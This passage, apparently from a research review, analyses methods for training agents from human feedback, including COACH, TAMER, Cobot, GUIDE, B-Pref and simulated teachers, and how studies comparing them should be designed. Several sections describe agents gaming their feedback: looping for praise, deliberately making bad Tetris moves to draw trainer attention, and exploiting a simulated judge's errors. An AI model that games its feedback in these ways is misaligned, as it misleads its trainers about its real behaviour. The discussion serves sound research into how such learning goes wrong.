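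The proof for correct-or-not feedback assumes that a correct policy goes on earning 1 at every step forever. If feedback stops when Kermitbot reaches the water, E-COACH has the same incentive to go in circles as any other algorithm that adds up praise. The original COACH has a milder form of this problem when it uses a long trace, because later praise also strengthens earlier actions. Feedback that equals the true advantage avoids the problem, because it averages zero once the agent follows its usual policy.

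E-COACH learned from all three kinds of feedback in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Formulas generated the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show which kind people give or how well the algorithm works when they make mistakes or give no feedback.

### Reusing old feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to a neural network that learns from images. This version, Deep COACH, learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in a slowed-down version of the video game Minecraft. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. The original COACH, given the same pre-trained image features, did not learn either task reliably. The trainers were two of the researchers, so this too is evidence about what the algorithm can do with expert feedback.

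The COACH update has little effect on an action the agent already takes almost every time. If Kermitbot goes right 99% of the time, a punishment with α = 0.2 lowers the score for going right by only 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. Arumugam and colleagues saw COACH get stuck repeating one action that no amount of feedback could change. Deep COACH therefore adds a term that keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so that a few signals can change which action is most likely.

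The agent always took its most probable action, to make its behaviour easier to judge. But a trainer then sees the same behaviour whether that action has a probability of 51% or 99%, and may stop giving feedback before the agent has learned the action reliably.

Deep COACH also stores each signal with up to ten preceding steps and learns from it repeatedly. This lets it learn more from each key press, but feedback that depends on the policy can go out of date. In the example with Q values of 2, 5 and 8, praise for the middle action is right at first but wrong once the dog has learned the best one. The software gives an old signal less weight if the agent has since become less likely to take that action, but it can't turn the praise into criticism.

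Arumugam and colleagues report that updates from stored feedback sometimes caused temporary lapses late in the patrol task. They attribute the lapses to the network's tendency to forget, but outdated praise could also have contributed. An experimenter could check by discarding feedback older than a few minutes and seeing whether the lapses become rarer.

### Four reasons for falling or drifting feedback

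The trainers of Deep COACH gave less feedback as the agent improved, which Arumugam and colleagues interpret as a sign that feedback depends on the policy. But trainers may give less feedback for several reasons. They may be satisfied and have nothing to correct, be too tired to pay attention, or have raised their standards and stopped praising behaviour that was good enough before. They may also have changed their minds about how the agent learns, though this can increase feedback too. Sophie's trainers gave more once they realised it was working.

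The right response depends on why the trainer's feedback changed. Silence means approval if the trainer is satisfied, but it is uninformative if the trainer is tired. If the trainer's standards have risen, old ratings are misleading, but a new theory about the learner may change only how the trainer uses the buttons.

An experimenter can distinguish these causes with three checks. The first is to make the agent repeat an early mistake near the end of the session. The second is to replay an early move and ask for a private rating that the agent doesn't learn from. The third is to give a separate group an agent that secretly stops learning once it is moderately good.

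| Cause | Response to a late mistake | Private rating of an early move | Feedback to an agent that has stopped learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | As prompt as before | Unchanged | Stays level while mistakes continue |
| Fatigue | Slow or missing | More erratic, with no consistent shift | Falls with time |
| Raised standards | Prompt, perhaps harsher | Lower | Changes less than with an improving agent |
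| New idea of how the agent learns | Depends on the new idea | Unchanged | May change as the trainer tries other signals |

More than one cause can operate at once, so the checks work best together. For example, if a participant responds quickly to a late mistake, fatigue is unlikely, but only the private rating can show whether the participant's standards have risen. A short interview would help identify any new theory the participant has formed about the learner, since many theories could produce the same change in button presses.

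### Cobot's quiet users

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe an early encounter with this problem, in an experiment that ran from May to October 2000 in the online world LambdaMOO. Every few minutes, their agent, Cobot, chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people declare that they share a sentiment. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands. Friendly or hostile gestures, such as hugging or spanking it, counted as weaker signals.

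Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users gave very few, but one, called User M, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of everyone present.

Isbell and colleagues argue that the agent did learn, even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. User M liked roll calls, and the policy learned for M chose them 99% of the time. User S preferred comments on the social scene, and the policy learned for S chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. Yet both users gave feedback less often as the experiment went on. The researchers conclude that satisfied users stop responding, and that tastes change as people get bored with a feature.

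Their data help to rule out growing anger. Net reward and the total amount of feedback (rewards plus punishments) both fell. If users had simply become more critical, net reward would still have fallen, but the total would have stayed level or risen.

The data are less helpful for telling satisfaction from boredom or fatigue. User M could have stopped responding because Cobot had learned to start roll calls, or because five months of roll calls had become tedious. Since Cobot blended several users' preferences, M would still have seen other actions when other users were present. If M kept punishing those other actions while ignoring roll calls, satisfaction would be the better explanation, but if M ignored both, boredom or fatigue would be more likely.

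Isbell and colleagues checked Cobot's learning against the actions each user had rewarded, rather than relying on average reward. They compared those actions with the policy Cobot had learned for that user and with what Cobot did when the user was present. This shows whether Cobot learned what the user had rewarded, but it can't detect a preference that has changed since the user stopped giving feedback.

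### Agents that misbehave when ignored

If trainers give less feedback when an agent behaves well, the agent might get more by behaving badly. Knox and colleagues tested this with students who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In the "greedy" group of 19 students, each agent always made the move with the highest predicted reward. In the "reactive" group of 30, each agent made worse moves when its trainer's feedback became less frequent.

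The software measured feedback frequency as a weighted average in which the latest move counted for 80%, so a single move without feedback had a large effect. The reactive agent then chose at random among its best, second-best, upper-quartile, median and worst moves, and was generally more likely to choose bad ones as the frequency fell.

If trainers of the reactive agent gave more feedback than trainers of the greedy agent, they could be responding to bad moves in general, or they could have learned that staying silent leads to bad moves. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a yoked control group of another 30 students, each matched to a trainer in the reactive group. At each point in training, a student's agent had the same tendency to make bad moves as the matched trainer's agent. That tendency followed the trainer's feedback record, so the student's own silence did not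 affect it.

The greedy agents learned significantly better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked agents (p = 0.024). The amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. Misbehaving on purpose therefore impaired learning and had no clear benefit.

The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, because they reasoned that a deliberately bad move stands out only if the agent usually plays well. They also dropped the early part of training and anyone matched to an excluded trainer. This left 16 greedy, 10 reactive and 10 yoked participants. Among these participants, the reactive agents received more feedback than the greedy ones, but the difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1).

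This is weak evidence that misbehaviour attracts feedback. The selection kept 84% of the greedy group but only a third of each of the others, and it depended on agent performance, which the conditions had affected. Random assignment therefore no longer guarantees comparable groups. People who can train a good agent despite its misbehaviour may be unusually attentive to begin with. Knox and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as establishing a causal link between misbehaviour and teacher attention.

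The researchers suggest two reasons why misbehaving agents learned less. Bad moves may have produced examples that didn't help the agents choose between good moves, or frustrated trainers may have given worse feedback. To tell which is right, the researchers propose replacing everyone's feedback on the recorded moves with labels from one fixed function. If the greedy group's examples still trained better agents, the moves would be responsible.

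### Showing trainers the agent's progress

An agent can also influence its trainer through a display. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris agents over the internet for as long as they liked during a week. Sixteen saw only the game, 16 saw the game and a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and 19 saw the game and a bar chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move. The software measured uncertainty by how different the current situation was from the three most similar ones that had already received feedback.

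| Display | Increase in feedback over the control group | Final lines cleared per game |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

Both increases in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in performance were not (p = 0.27 and 0.24), even in one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach. The paper's summary still presents the performance differences as effects of the displays. The safe conclusion is that displays can greatly increase the amount of feedback without clearly improving what the agent learns.

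The uncertainty display may have misled trainers about what the agent needed. Any feedback, right or wrong, made similar situations count as less uncertain, so trainers could shrink the bars by pressing either key. To test whether this could explain the low scores, Li and colleagues added random feedback to 25% of the unrated moves in the control group's recordings. Agents trained on the altered recordings performed about as well as those in the uncertainty group.

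The match shows only that careless feedback could have done the damage. The researchers picked the best-fitting of several percentages, and even that one failed to reproduce the uncertainty levels later in training. Asking trainers to rate a sample of moves privately would show whether they had pressed keys for moves they had no opinion about.

### Comparing only moments close together

Instead of trying to influence trainers, an algorithm can avoid comparing feedback from different stages of a session. Pref-GUIDE takes this approach with the live ratings of *GUIDE* trainers. Ji and Chen assume that a person's standards stay about the same for five seconds, during which the software records ten ratings. It compares every rating with every other, which gives 45 pairs. For each pair, it records which moment the trainer rated higher, or no preference if the ratings differ by less than 5% of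 the total range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1). A reward model then learns from the pairs with the standard formula for comparisons.

Suppose a trainer rates three moments 0.30, 0.34 and 0.60. When the ratings are turned into comparisons, the first two count as equal and the third is better than both. If the trainer later becomes stricter and rates three similar moments −0.10, −0.06 and 0.20, the comparisons stay the same. A model fitted to the raw numbers would have to fit two very different ratings for each moment.

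The method removes shifts that affect all the ratings in a window equally, but not shifts that depend on the situation, such as when a trainer expects more of the agent once a treasure is in view. The 45 pairs provide more training examples, but no more information from the trainer than the ten ratings they came from.

Ji and Chen tested the reward models after the trainers had left. All agents resumed from saved points in the original *GUIDE* sessions and trained for another 15 minutes in a bowling game or 50 minutes in two search games. With ratings from the 15 people with the highest cognitive test scores, Pref-GUIDE's agents did better in all three games than agents trained on the raw ratings. With all 50 people's ratings, they did slightly worse in the treasure-finding game. The researchers present these results as learning curves, which show the direction of the differences more clearly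 than their size. A second version, which pools many people's reward models, did well with both groups.

### How strong is the evidence of drift?

Ji and Chen's main evidence that trainers raise their standards is a set of plots. They used a neural network to summarise the images from each short stretch of play. They then used t-SNE to arrange the summaries on a flat map, where similar stretches tend to lie close together. They coloured each point by its rating, and neighbouring points often had very different colours.

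The plots show inconsistency, but they don't show that it developed over time, because the map doesn't represent time. Flattening complex data onto a map can also put dissimilar stretches of the data next to each other.

The researchers also show pairs of stretches that look almost identical, come from moments at least 100 steps apart, and received very different ratings. These pairs address the worry about the map, but all of them, across the three games, come from one participant. Each stretch also contains only three images, so it doesn't show what happened before. A trainer might reasonably praise an agent for entering a corner for the first time and criticise it for returning to a corner it has already searched.

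The strongest support comes from a different test, in which agents performed worse when Ji and Chen drew comparisons from the whole session instead of from five-second windows. The ratings came from the same people, so ratings close together in time seem easier to compare. However, moments far apart also tend to show more varied situations, which may be harder to compare even if the trainer's standards never change.

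If trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, they should usually give the later of two similar stretches of behaviour the lower rating. Counting how often this happens across all 50 trainers in Ji and Chen's data could test this directly. But when Yu and colleagues showed people the same clips twice, average ratings rose more often than they fell. Experimenters should therefore measure the direction of any drift, and include an agent that doesn't change for comparison, before attributing the drift to the agent's progress.

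## Differences between participants, and simulated participants

Feedback varies between trainers as well as within a session. Two related studies from Duke University, each with 50 participants, measured how much the trainer affects the trained agent.

### Fifty trainers and three games

The trainers in *GUIDE* were adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithm, and they gave continuous ratings with a mouse. In the bowling game, the agent chose where to release the ball and when and how to steer it. In the treasure game, it searched a partly visible maze, and in hide-and-seek, it chased a scripted opponent through a similar maze.

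The software added the trainer's rating to the game's own reward:

reward = rating + game reward.

In the two maze games, the agent lost 1 point per step and gained 10 for succeeding. Ratings ran from −1 to 1, so even the highest rating at every step could only cancel the step penalty. No loop could have a positive total, so these agents could not get stuck in positive circuits as Kermitbot did. But high ratings also weakened the agent's incentive to finish quickly. A constant rating of 0.8, for example, would reduce the penalty from 1 point per step to 0.2.

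Each agent trained for ten minutes with a person and then for ten minutes with a neural network that had learned to imitate that person's ratings. (Ji and Chen, who reused the recordings, report five minutes of human feedback for bowling.) The researchers compared these agents with several others.

| Agent | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| DDPG and SAC, two standard algorithms | Game reward |
| A version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions | Positive and negative feedback from a person |
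| GUIDE, built on DDPG | Game reward and a person's ratings |
| Programmed feedback (maze games only) | Game reward and a detailed reward for exploring and approaching the target |

In bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's, and GUIDE reached DDPG's final level in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

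The comparison with DDPG is more informative because the two agents used the same learning algorithm. However, ratings that were positive on average would have softened the step penalty regardless of what the trainer was reacting to. An experimenter could test for this by giving another group of agents the same ratings in shuffled order. Unlike Deep TAMER, GUIDE also received the game reward, used a continuous scale instead of two buttons, and added up future reward, so that comparison doesn't show that the scale was responsible for the result.

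### What predicted a good trainer

Before training, participants took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when the screen changed colour, predicted where a moving ball would go, solved two kinds of puzzle about rotating and fitting shapes, and identified a maze from a video of an agent moving through it.

People who ranked higher on the tests trained better agents (p = 0.001). The paper gives the correlation as 7.522, but a correlation can't exceed 1. With 50 people, a p-value of 0.001 would normally correspond to a correlation of about 0.45. In that case, test ranking would account for about 20% of the variation in agents' scores.

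The rotation and fitting puzzles were the best predictors overall, and quicker reactions were associated with better hide-and-seek agents. These specific links are less certain than the overall one because six tests and three games make 18 pairs, and about one pair would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The second study, *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), provides some support. It introduced an open-source platform for experiments with people and AI agents, which can run many sessions in parallel and record eye movements, heart activity and brain signals during games. The researchers used it to test all 50 participants within a week. Each participant took the same six tests and trained Deep TAMER agents on the same three games by clicking positive and negative buttons.

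People who did better at predicting the ball's movement, rotating shapes and fitting shapes trained significantly better treasure-finding agents. People with quicker reactions again trained better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues removed outliers first, and dropped the maze test because the remaining participants did equally well on it. They decline to draw a general conclusion from these early results. The main predictors were the same in both studies, but it's unclear whether the participants were different people, so the second study may not independently confirm the first.

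Spatial skill may help people judge how an agent is moving through a maze. But attentive or motivated people could do well on the tests and also train better agents, even if spatial skill had no effect on the training. A non-spatial test of sustained attention would help separate these explanations.

The link with reaction time could also come from the software. *GUIDE* shifted everyone's ratings back by the same delay, 1 second in the maze games and 2 seconds in bowling. The researchers chose these delays after trying the system themselves. If a participant took 1.6 seconds to respond in a maze game, the software would apply each rating to a moment 0.6 seconds too late. Measuring each person's delay during practice would show whether slower people are worse trainers or whether the fixed delay just suits them less well.

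Both studies also report results separately for the 15 people with the highest test scores. This is safer than selecting people by how well their agents did, because the tests came before the training. But those results describe what able trainers can achieve. An experimenter who wants to know how well a method works for the public needs the results from all 50 participants.

### Combining feedback from several trainers

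Pooling feedback can make an agent less dependent on any one trainer. If everyone rates the same clips, averaging the ratings of n trainers divides the random error by √n, so 25 trainers reduce it to a fifth. When trainers choose between two buttons, the software can take a majority vote. If each trainer judges a move correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five trainers is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98%.

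Voting doesn't help when trainers make the same error. If a robot's arm hides a fallen cup from all five trainers, all five will approve the failure.

A majority vote also treats a careful trainer and a careless one alike. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, proposed a system that estimates each trainer's reliability from how often they agree with the group:

reliability = (α + 1) / (α + β + 2).

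Here α measures how much a trainer has agreed with the group's past decisions, and β measures how much the trainer has disagreed with them. Confident decisions count for more. A new trainer starts at 0.5.

Suppose one trainer with a reliability of 0.9 approves a move and two trainers with reliabilities of 0.6 disapprove. A majority vote would reject the move. If reliability is the probability of being right, the evidence for approval is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the evidence against it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the move is good is therefore 0.144 / 0.18 = 80%. Early on, when the system has little information about the trainers, it relies more on a simpler weighted vote. It also requests feedback on a move again if its earlier decision was uncertain.

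Guo and colleagues tested the system with simulated trainers who differed in accuracy. It was nearly always more accurate than voting, except when all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. In a grid world with five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, agents learned about 90% of the best solution, compared with about 70% for agents with one trainer. The simulated trainers' errors were independent, though, and the system needs this because it has no correct answers to check the trainers against. If most trainers share a misconception, it will rate the few who are right as unreliable.

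### Voting with fifty reward models

Ji and Chen tried another approach, Pref-GUIDE Voting, on the recorded *GUIDE* ratings. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 participants, using comparisons between moments close together in time. All 50 models then voted on which of two short stretches of behaviour was better, and Ji and Chen trained a final reward model on the share of votes each stretch received.

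If 40 of the 50 models prefer stretch A, the label is 0.8. With the standard formula for comparisons, the final model fits this label best when A's score is higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. If only 26 prefer A, the best difference is 0.08. A majority vote would give both pairs a label of 1, and training would keep pushing the scores apart even where the models were almost evenly split.

The researchers compared Pref-GUIDE Voting with a majority vote and with a single reward model trained on everyone's data. The single model did better in bowling, but Pref-GUIDE Voting did better in both maze games, where it also beat the programmed feedback that the researchers had treated as an approximate upper limit. It worked about as well with all 50 participants as with the 15 who had the highest test scores.

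Ji and Chen counted which participants' models had voted for the winning side.

| Participants, by test score | Share of participants | Bowling | Treasure | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 30% | 30.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Middle 20 | 40% | 39.2% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| Bottom 15 | 30% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 29.0% |

They interpret the table as evidence that no group dominated the vote. Since every model had one vote, the shares measure how often each group's models sided with the majority. The top and bottom groups did this almost equally often in the treasure game, and the top group did it about 7% more often in hide-and-seek. People with low test scores therefore seem to have preferred much the same behaviour as everyone else. Their agents may have done worse because their ratings were noisier, a problem that voting can fix.

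### When voting hides a disagreement

All the *GUIDE* participants had the same goal, such as finding the treasure quickly. Voting can be misleading when people want different things.

Suppose 50 people judge how a robot should pass them in a corridor. Thirty want it to pass quickly and close by, and 20 want it to slow down and keep its distance. Everyone is certain and answers accurately. A majority vote produces a robot that 20 people dislike. Averaging the votes into a label of 0.6 doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that maximises the resulting reward will still pass close by. The label would also be the same if all 50 people were unsure and each leaned slightly towards the faster robot.

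Weighting participants by estimated reliability makes this worse because the 20 people keep disagreeing with the group, which lowers their estimated reliability. Once it drops below 0.5, the formula treats their approval as evidence that a move is bad.

An experimenter can distinguish disagreement between participants from individual doubt by asking each person the same question twice. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing the faster robot each time, each person's two answers will match 52% of the time. If 30 people always prefer the faster robot and 20 always prefer the slower one, the answers will match every time. In the second case, separate reward models for the two groups would serve people better than a pooled one.

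### Simulated teachers with built-in faults

Many researchers avoid the cost of recruiting people by using simulated teachers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review which found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed from 2012 to 2024 were tested on people other than the researchers.

The simplest simulated teacher compares two clips by adding up their coded rewards and always picks the higher total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made this teacher less perfect. Their teacher gives a clip of H steps the score

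R = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ rₜ,

where rₜ is the coded reward at step t. It then chooses between two clips with the standard formula for comparisons, using βR as each clip's score. The teacher chooses at random when β = 0 and always picks the higher score as β approaches infinity. The researchers tested five faults, one at a time.

| Fault | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Choose with the standard formula | β = 1 |
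| Short-sightedness | Give earlier steps less weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Mistakes | Reverse the answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipped queries | Give no answer if both clips' total rewards are below δ_skip | δ_skip > 0 |
| Ties | Label the clips as equal if their totals differ by less than δ_equal | δ_equal > 0 |

Random choice and mistakes produce different errors. The randomly choosing teacher picks the worse of two clips 2% of the time when they differ by 4 points, but 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5 points. The mistaken teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases, much as a person might sometimes press the wrong key. The short-sighted teacher judges a clip mainly by its end. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip has less than 1% of the weight of the last.

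Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both generally did well when the labels were correct but often did poorly when the labels included random choices or mistakes. On the harder walking task, a teacher that skipped queries or declared ties was more useful than one that always picked the better clip. This may be because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips makes a trivial difference look important.

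### What these teachers leave out

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated teacher with a single fault may not match real behaviour, and suggest combining several faults. But even a combination would lack many of the habits that researchers have observed in people.

| What people may do | What the *B-Pref* teacher does |
|---|---|
| Change their standards during a session | Uses the same reward function throughout |
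| Judge a move against the agent's earlier behaviour | Scores each clip on its own |
| Consider where a clip leaves the agent | Counts only the reward within the clip |
| Approve a failure that looks like a success | Uses the true reward, including for hidden events |
| Differ in what they want | Always wants what the programmer coded |

Most of the faults that *B-Pref* simulates add noise or remove information, and collecting more answers can usually compensate for them. The habits in this table can push feedback in a consistent direction, so an algorithm may pass every *B-Pref* test and still learn the wrong behaviour from people. The simulated teacher also answers questions about clips, so *B-Pref* can't test how an algorithm copes with late key presses or silence during live training.

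Newer simulations cover more kinds of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. For comparisons, they added noise to the underlying rewards instead of reversing answers at random, so errors occurred mostly between clips with similar rewards. They had to choose the amount of noise themselves and call for studies with people to find realistic values.

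### People and simulated teachers on the same tasks

A few studies have trained some agents on human feedback and others on simulated feedback. An influential early example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers compared agents trained on 700 human answers with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a perfect simulated teacher.

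Depending on the task, a human answer was between half as useful as a simulated answer and equally useful. Only Ant, a four-legged robot, learned better from human answers than from simulated ones. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found simulated feedback more effective than human feedback in Atari games.

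These comparisons favour the simulated teacher, because the same coded reward determines both its answers and the agent's final score. A person who values something else, such as smooth movement, will seem to make errors. People can do better when the simulated teacher's standard is too narrow. The Pac-Man volunteers, for example, accepted several good strategies, while the simulated teacher accepted only one.

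In a recent comparison using ratings, Kharyal and colleagues developed an algorithm called R4, which takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the ratings. The loss is the average squared difference between the two. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The algorithm needs only the order of the classes, so it doesn't matter how far apart a person imagines "neutral" and "good" to be.

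Eight people rated recorded clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could use as many rating classes as they liked, and each used 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a class. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar coded returns, which the simulated teacher never did.

Agents trained with R4 on these ratings still did significantly better on both tasks than agents trained with the rating method of White and colleagues. On the hopping task, the R4 agents had an average final score of 1,410, compared with 724 for the other agents. For the robot arm, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

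Kharyal and colleagues conclude that R4 handles variable human feedback well. The small gap is encouraging, but the study made it easier for people to match the simulated teacher. The instructions described good and bad behaviour in detail and ranked typical outcomes from falling over immediately to hopping several times in a row. Participants could also replay clips and skip uncertain ones, and seven of the eight had a background in computing or AI. With less guidance, less experienced participants might differ more from the simulation. Since nobody trained a live agent, the study can't show whether people would change their ratings as the agent improved.

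### Stand-ins that learn from people

Researchers can simulate a participant by training a model on people's feedback instead of programming a teacher by hand. *GUIDE* did this for the second half of training. The researchers illustrated the model's predictions on new behaviour but didn't ask the participants to rate that behaviour. The agents also continued to receive the game reward, so their later progress doesn't prove that the model's feedback matched what its trainer would have given.

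Language models allow the same approach on a much larger scale. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) simulated human choices using a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of answers from a smaller language model, the simulation scored both answers, converted the scores to a probability with the standard formula for comparisons, and drew a choice from that probability.

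The researchers' algorithm updated the language model as choices arrived and selected the pairs whose outcomes were most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the algorithm matched a conventional method that had used 200,000. The researchers project a 1,000-fold reduction in the data needed at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation from the fitted curves.

The same simulator also judged the final models, so the experiment shows that the algorithm learns the simulator's preferences efficiently, but people might not prefer the resulting answers. If the simulator overrates confident mistakes, the algorithm can learn to make them and the measured win rate will rise. The simulated choices also contained exactly the kind of noise that the algorithm's formula assumes. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much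 larger than the models it trains, so its choices are more complex. However, preferences that are harder to learn could still differ from people's.

An experimenter can check a simulated participant by having people answer a random sample of the same questions, including some about behaviour from the end of training, when the agent has had the most opportunity to exploit the simulated participant's errors. Perfect agreement is unrealistic because people's own answers vary. When Yu and colleagues' participants judged the same clips as good or bad twice, their answers matched 76.3% of the time. If the two answers were independent and people's standards stayed the same, even a perfect model of each person could predict at most about 86% of their answers. The pattern of disagreements also matters, because a simulated participant that makes random errors 15% of the time does less harm than one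 that always approves the same kind of failure.

### What to test in simulation

Simulated teachers are good for finding faults in software. *CREW* includes them for this purpose, but Zhang and colleagues warn against using them as replacements for people. If an agent can't learn from perfect, immediate feedback, it is unlikely to learn from a person's. Simulations also let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the error rate, which human participants can't adjust precisely.

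A simulated participant has only the habits its programmer included, so researchers can't use one to find out whether people understand the buttons, tire of the task, or change how they teach when the agent doesn't respond to their feedback. Once researchers have observed such a habit in people, they can use a simulation to test how it would affect an algorithm. For example, a programmer could make a simulated teacher raise its standards as the agent improves, and then measure how much this harms the agent's learning.

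An experimenter can combine the two methods by running a small pilot study to get rough estimates of participants' delays, error rates and changes in standards, then simulating teachers across the whole range observed. If one algorithm performs best throughout that range, a modest study with new participants may be enough to confirm the result. If the best algorithm depends on the settings, the experimenter can't settle the question by simulation, and the main study needs enough participants to represent the different kinds of trainer.

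## Comparing conditions without confounds

A study with plenty of participants can still give the wrong answer if its conditions differ in more than one way. Suppose researchers want to know whether human feedback speeds up learning. They give Kermitbot a coded reward of −1 for every move and +10 for reaching the water. Some robots learn from this reward alone, while others also receive +1 or −1 whenever a trainer presses a key. Four of the researchers act as trainers, and each trains one robot with a basic algorithm and then another with an improved one.

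The team counts how many attempts a robot makes before it first takes a nearly direct route, and excludes any trainer whose robot never does. Robots without a trainer need 60 attempts on average, while robots with a trainer need 40 with the basic algorithm and 30 with the improved one. The team concludes that human feedback can halve the training a robot needs, and that the improved algorithm is better than the basic one. The study has seven faults, and neither conclusion is reliable until the team fixes them.

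### Useful feedback or just more reward

The robots with trainers received extra reward as well as human judgement. Extra reward can change how much a robot explores, even when the reward is unrelated to the robot's actions. Steady praise also reduces the net penalty for each move, as high ratings could in *GUIDE*.

To separate the two effects, the team can give further groups of robots feedback that doesn't depend on their behaviour.

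| Control feedback | What it has in common with real feedback | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer's average, added to every move | Total reward | Any variation |
| The trainer's own signals, in shuffled order | Number and strength of signals | The trainer's rhythm, and any link to behaviour |
| Signals replayed from another robot's session | Number, strength and rhythm of signals | Any link to this robot's behaviour |

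Suppose robots with replayed feedback need 45 attempts. The improved algorithm needed 30 fewer attempts than robots with no feedback, but only 15 of those 30 depended on a trainer watching the particular robot being trained.

These controls rule out the explanation that any reward would have helped, and they take computer time but no extra participants. Replayed feedback may slightly understate the value of watching, because all the robots start in the same cell and an early signal from another session can be right by chance.

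### Counting the trainer's time

The team counted attempts, which leaves out the trainer's time. If an attempt takes 50 moves on average, 30 attempts with a trainer take 1,500 moves, or 20 minutes at 0.8 seconds per move. Without a trainer, the robot needs 60 attempts, or 3,000 moves, but a simulator that runs 10,000 moves a second finishes them in 0.3 seconds, 4,000 times faster than training with human feedback.

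The result differs for a physical robot, which can't run faster than real time. Feedback cuts its training from 40 minutes to 20, but requires 20 minutes of a person's attention.

The team should report results by number of moves, by elapsed time and by minutes of human work, including briefing and practice. A stronger control gives a programmer the same number of minutes to improve the coded reward. This requires another group of participants but shows whether giving feedback is a good use of a person's time.

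### Who trains, and in what order

Researchers who train their own agents know how the algorithm interprets a key press, and they want it to work. Studies can avoid this bias by recruiting people who know neither the algorithm nor the hypothesis, and having someone brief them who doesn't know which algorithm they will use. Recruiting and briefing outsiders takes money and time, and because they vary more than a few experts do, the study needs more of them. The researchers' own results are still useful as an estimate of what an expert can achieve, if the paper reports them separately.

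The trainers in the example also had more practice by the time they used the improved algorithm. If practice saves 10 attempts, it explains the whole difference between 40 and 30. In that case, trainers who start with the improved algorithm would need 40 attempts with it and then 30 with the basic one. If half the trainers use this order, both algorithms average 35 attempts and the apparent advantage disappears.

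With four conditions (A, B, C and D), a team can use the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each condition then appears once in every position and immediately follows every other condition once. This is a type of Latin square.

Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, found an order effect in an experiment that used a Latin square. In it, 24 people used the arrow keys to guide four agents, which differed in how they followed directions, through a Minecraft maze. People gave an agent less advice when they trained it in the second half of the session, except for one agent that followed directions only 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that people became tired or lost interest. In a second experiment, with 30 people and mazes that contained water hazards, the effect of order on advice was not significant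 (p = 0.078).

Balancing the order requires no extra resources, but it cancels the effect of practice only if practice helps equally in both orders. If a frustrating agent makes people careless with whichever agent comes next, the average will still be biased. The team can check for this bias by comparing only the first agent each person trained. Using a separate group for each agent removes the problem but requires many more participants.

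### Recorded behaviour or live training

Even with the order balanced, trainers in the two conditions judge different moves. A robot with the improved algorithm may sooner reach the far side of the maze, where good and bad moves are easier to tell apart. Its trainer could then give more accurate feedback for reasons unrelated to how the algorithm uses it.

Recordings solve this problem because everyone grades the same clips and the software trains both algorithms on the same grades, so any difference must come from the algorithms or from chance. But the graders never see a robot respond to them, so the experiment can't show whether trainers would praise less as the robot improves, change their strategy when their feedback has no effect, or give up in frustration. Live training includes these reactions, but the trainers no longer judge the same behaviour. Knox and Stone used both methods to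 study discount factors, first with stored reward models and then with live trainers.

Recordings are better for testing which algorithm learns more from a given set of judgements, and live training is better for testing which works best with people. If an algorithm wins with recordings but not with live trainers, the trainers' reactions to it may be cancelling its advantage.

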